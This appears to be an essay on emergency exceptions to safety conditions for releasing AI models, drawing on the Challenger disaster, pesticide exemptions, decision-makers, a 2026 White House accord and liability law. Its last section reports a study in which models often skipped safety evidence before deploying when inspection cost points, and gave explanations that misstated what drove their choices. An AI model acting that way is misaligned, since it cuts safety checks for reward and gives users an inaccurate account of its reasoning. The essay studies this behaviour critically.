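An exception can also last because people stop seeing it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket on a cold morning. Engineers had first found hot-gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, although the design allowed for none. The shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights brought worse damage, they widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

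Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, objected that she gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Perrow's explanation seems to fit that night better, while Vaughan's fits the years before it. Vaughan's explanation suggests adding a reviewer who has not grown used to the risk, and Perrow's suggests giving engineers the power to stop a launch.

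The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that NASA had placed a formal restriction on launches in 1985 because of O-ring damage, and that the manager of the booster project then waived it for six flights in a row before the accident. All 24 earlier shuttle missions had returned safely, but that record was still consistent with a loss rate as high as about 12% (the 95% upper bound).

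Pesticide regulation provides some evidence on renewals. In an emergency, the US Environmental Protection Agency can let a state use a pesticide for an unapproved purpose for up to a year. In 2019 it granted such exemptions to 11 states for sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that is toxic to bees. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that opposed the decision, counted ten states that had received one for at least four years in a row. A problem that returns every year for four years is hard to call an emergency. However, the group had reason to choose a striking case, so this example does not show how often exemptions are typically renewed. Renewal also does not prove that a product is dangerous, and the agency approved sulfoxaflor for wider use a few weeks later.

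An AI developer could keep the conditions for early deployment from loosening with each renewal by comparing every renewal request with the original conditions, not with the last renewal. It could allow itself one renewal and let an outside body decide on any others. It should also publish how many exceptions it has made, because four emergencies in a year would probably indicate poor planning.

### Who should decide

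Nobody involved has full knowledge and can act fast while also having no stake in the answer. The table compares five possible decision-makers, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Decision-maker | Knowledge | Speed | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can see every result and question the testers | Hours | Gains revenue and reputation from a release |
| Board | Depends on what managers tell it | Days | Has a duty to the company, but less daily pressure |
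| Outside reviewer | Understands testing, but may see only what the developer shares | Days, if already under contract | May want more work from the developer |
| Regulator | Can compare developers, but may lack expert staff | Days to months | May fear blame for a visible disaster more than for delay |
| Customer | Knows the need and the fallbacks best | Hours | Suffers if it goes without, but may not bear the harm to others |

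It makes sense to divide the decision so that the customer documents the need, the outside reviewer checks the test results and the list of gaps, and a regulator approves the release. Where no regulator has that power, an independent board committee is the next best choice. The chief executive should be able to refuse a release but not to approve one alone. Any of these parties should be able to suspend the model, since a mistaken suspension is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken release. A mistaken suspension can still lead to deaths in an emergency, so the others should review any suspension within hours.

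If there is no time for all this, the chief executive could approve a narrow use for 72 hours while the others review it. If they do not approve it by then, access ends. A regulator's approval would at least come from someone who does not profit from the release, though the political pressure on the FDA during the pandemic suggests that it would not guarantee a good decision.

#### The White House accord

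The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, could supply some of these people. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

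The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

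The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The four layers have no procedure for emergency releases. But an auditor that already knows a company's controls could, if the company asked, review an exception much faster than one hired during the emergency.

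### Liability

A developer that may have to pay for harm has a reason to estimate risks honestly. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if it had been careful. Kahn compares the developer to the owner of a tiger, who in many places is responsible if the animal hurts anyone.

American law on pandemic products takes the opposite approach. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, the health secretary can issue a declaration that protects the makers, distributors and administrators of certain products from almost all injury claims. The main exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Injured people can apply to a federal compensation programme, but by the end of 2025 it had paid fewer than 100 of more than 10,000 COVID-19 claims. The protection has also outlasted the public health emergency, which ended in May 2023. In December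 2024 the government extended the protection to the end of 2029.

There is a good argument for immunity. In the earlier example, the model averts harm of 90 and is worth releasing if the probability of a serious defect is below 9%. But if the developer would earn only 20 from the release and had to pay for the full 1,000 of harm from a defect, it would refuse whenever the probability was above 2%, and customers might go without a model they should have had.

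Full immunity would solve that problem but create a worse one, because the developer would then profit from the release however likely the defect was. A government could instead keep the developer fully liable and pay it 70 for the emergency service. The developer would then gain 90 in total, so it would release the model only if the probability of the defect was below 9%.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The developer would pay regardless of fault, but only up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable. A limit makes the risk easier to insure but weakens the developer's incentive to be careful. If payments stopped at 500 in the same example, the developer would accept a probability of up to 18%, twice the justified level. Kahn adds that strict liability might not work, could hold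 back open-source AI and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers.

The PREP Act is a poor model for AI, mainly because an untested AI model can harm people who never agreed to its use. An emergency should therefore not reduce a developer's liability to outsiders, and there is a reasonable case for making that liability strict. Customers who have read the list of missing tests could waive some of their claims until the expiry date. The developer should lose that protection if it hid a gap or fell behind on the remaining tests.

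### Advice from AI models

People facing such a decision may well ask an AI model for advice. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) tested whether four models would look at safety evidence before deploying a system in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned nothing. When a report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

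In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when doing so deducted no points. When it deducted 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because models had tended to skip the evidence in them, so the rates would probably be higher in a typical set.

Some of this skipping was sensible. If a problem always leads to a failure, inspecting saves 150 points whenever a problem exists. It therefore saves an average of 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10% and 105 when it is 70%, so giving up 60 points to inspect makes sense only in the second case. But raising the stated chance from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. The models responded far more to how severe a problem would be. For o3, the inspection rate rose from 15% for negligible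 problems to 89% for severe ones.

The models' explanations were also a poor guide to their choices, because they often cited probability even though it had little influence. The scenarios were artificial, and newer models may do better. For now, anyone consulting a model should first ask which missing tests could change the decision, without mentioning what the tests would cost, and then weigh the costs against the risks in a separate step.
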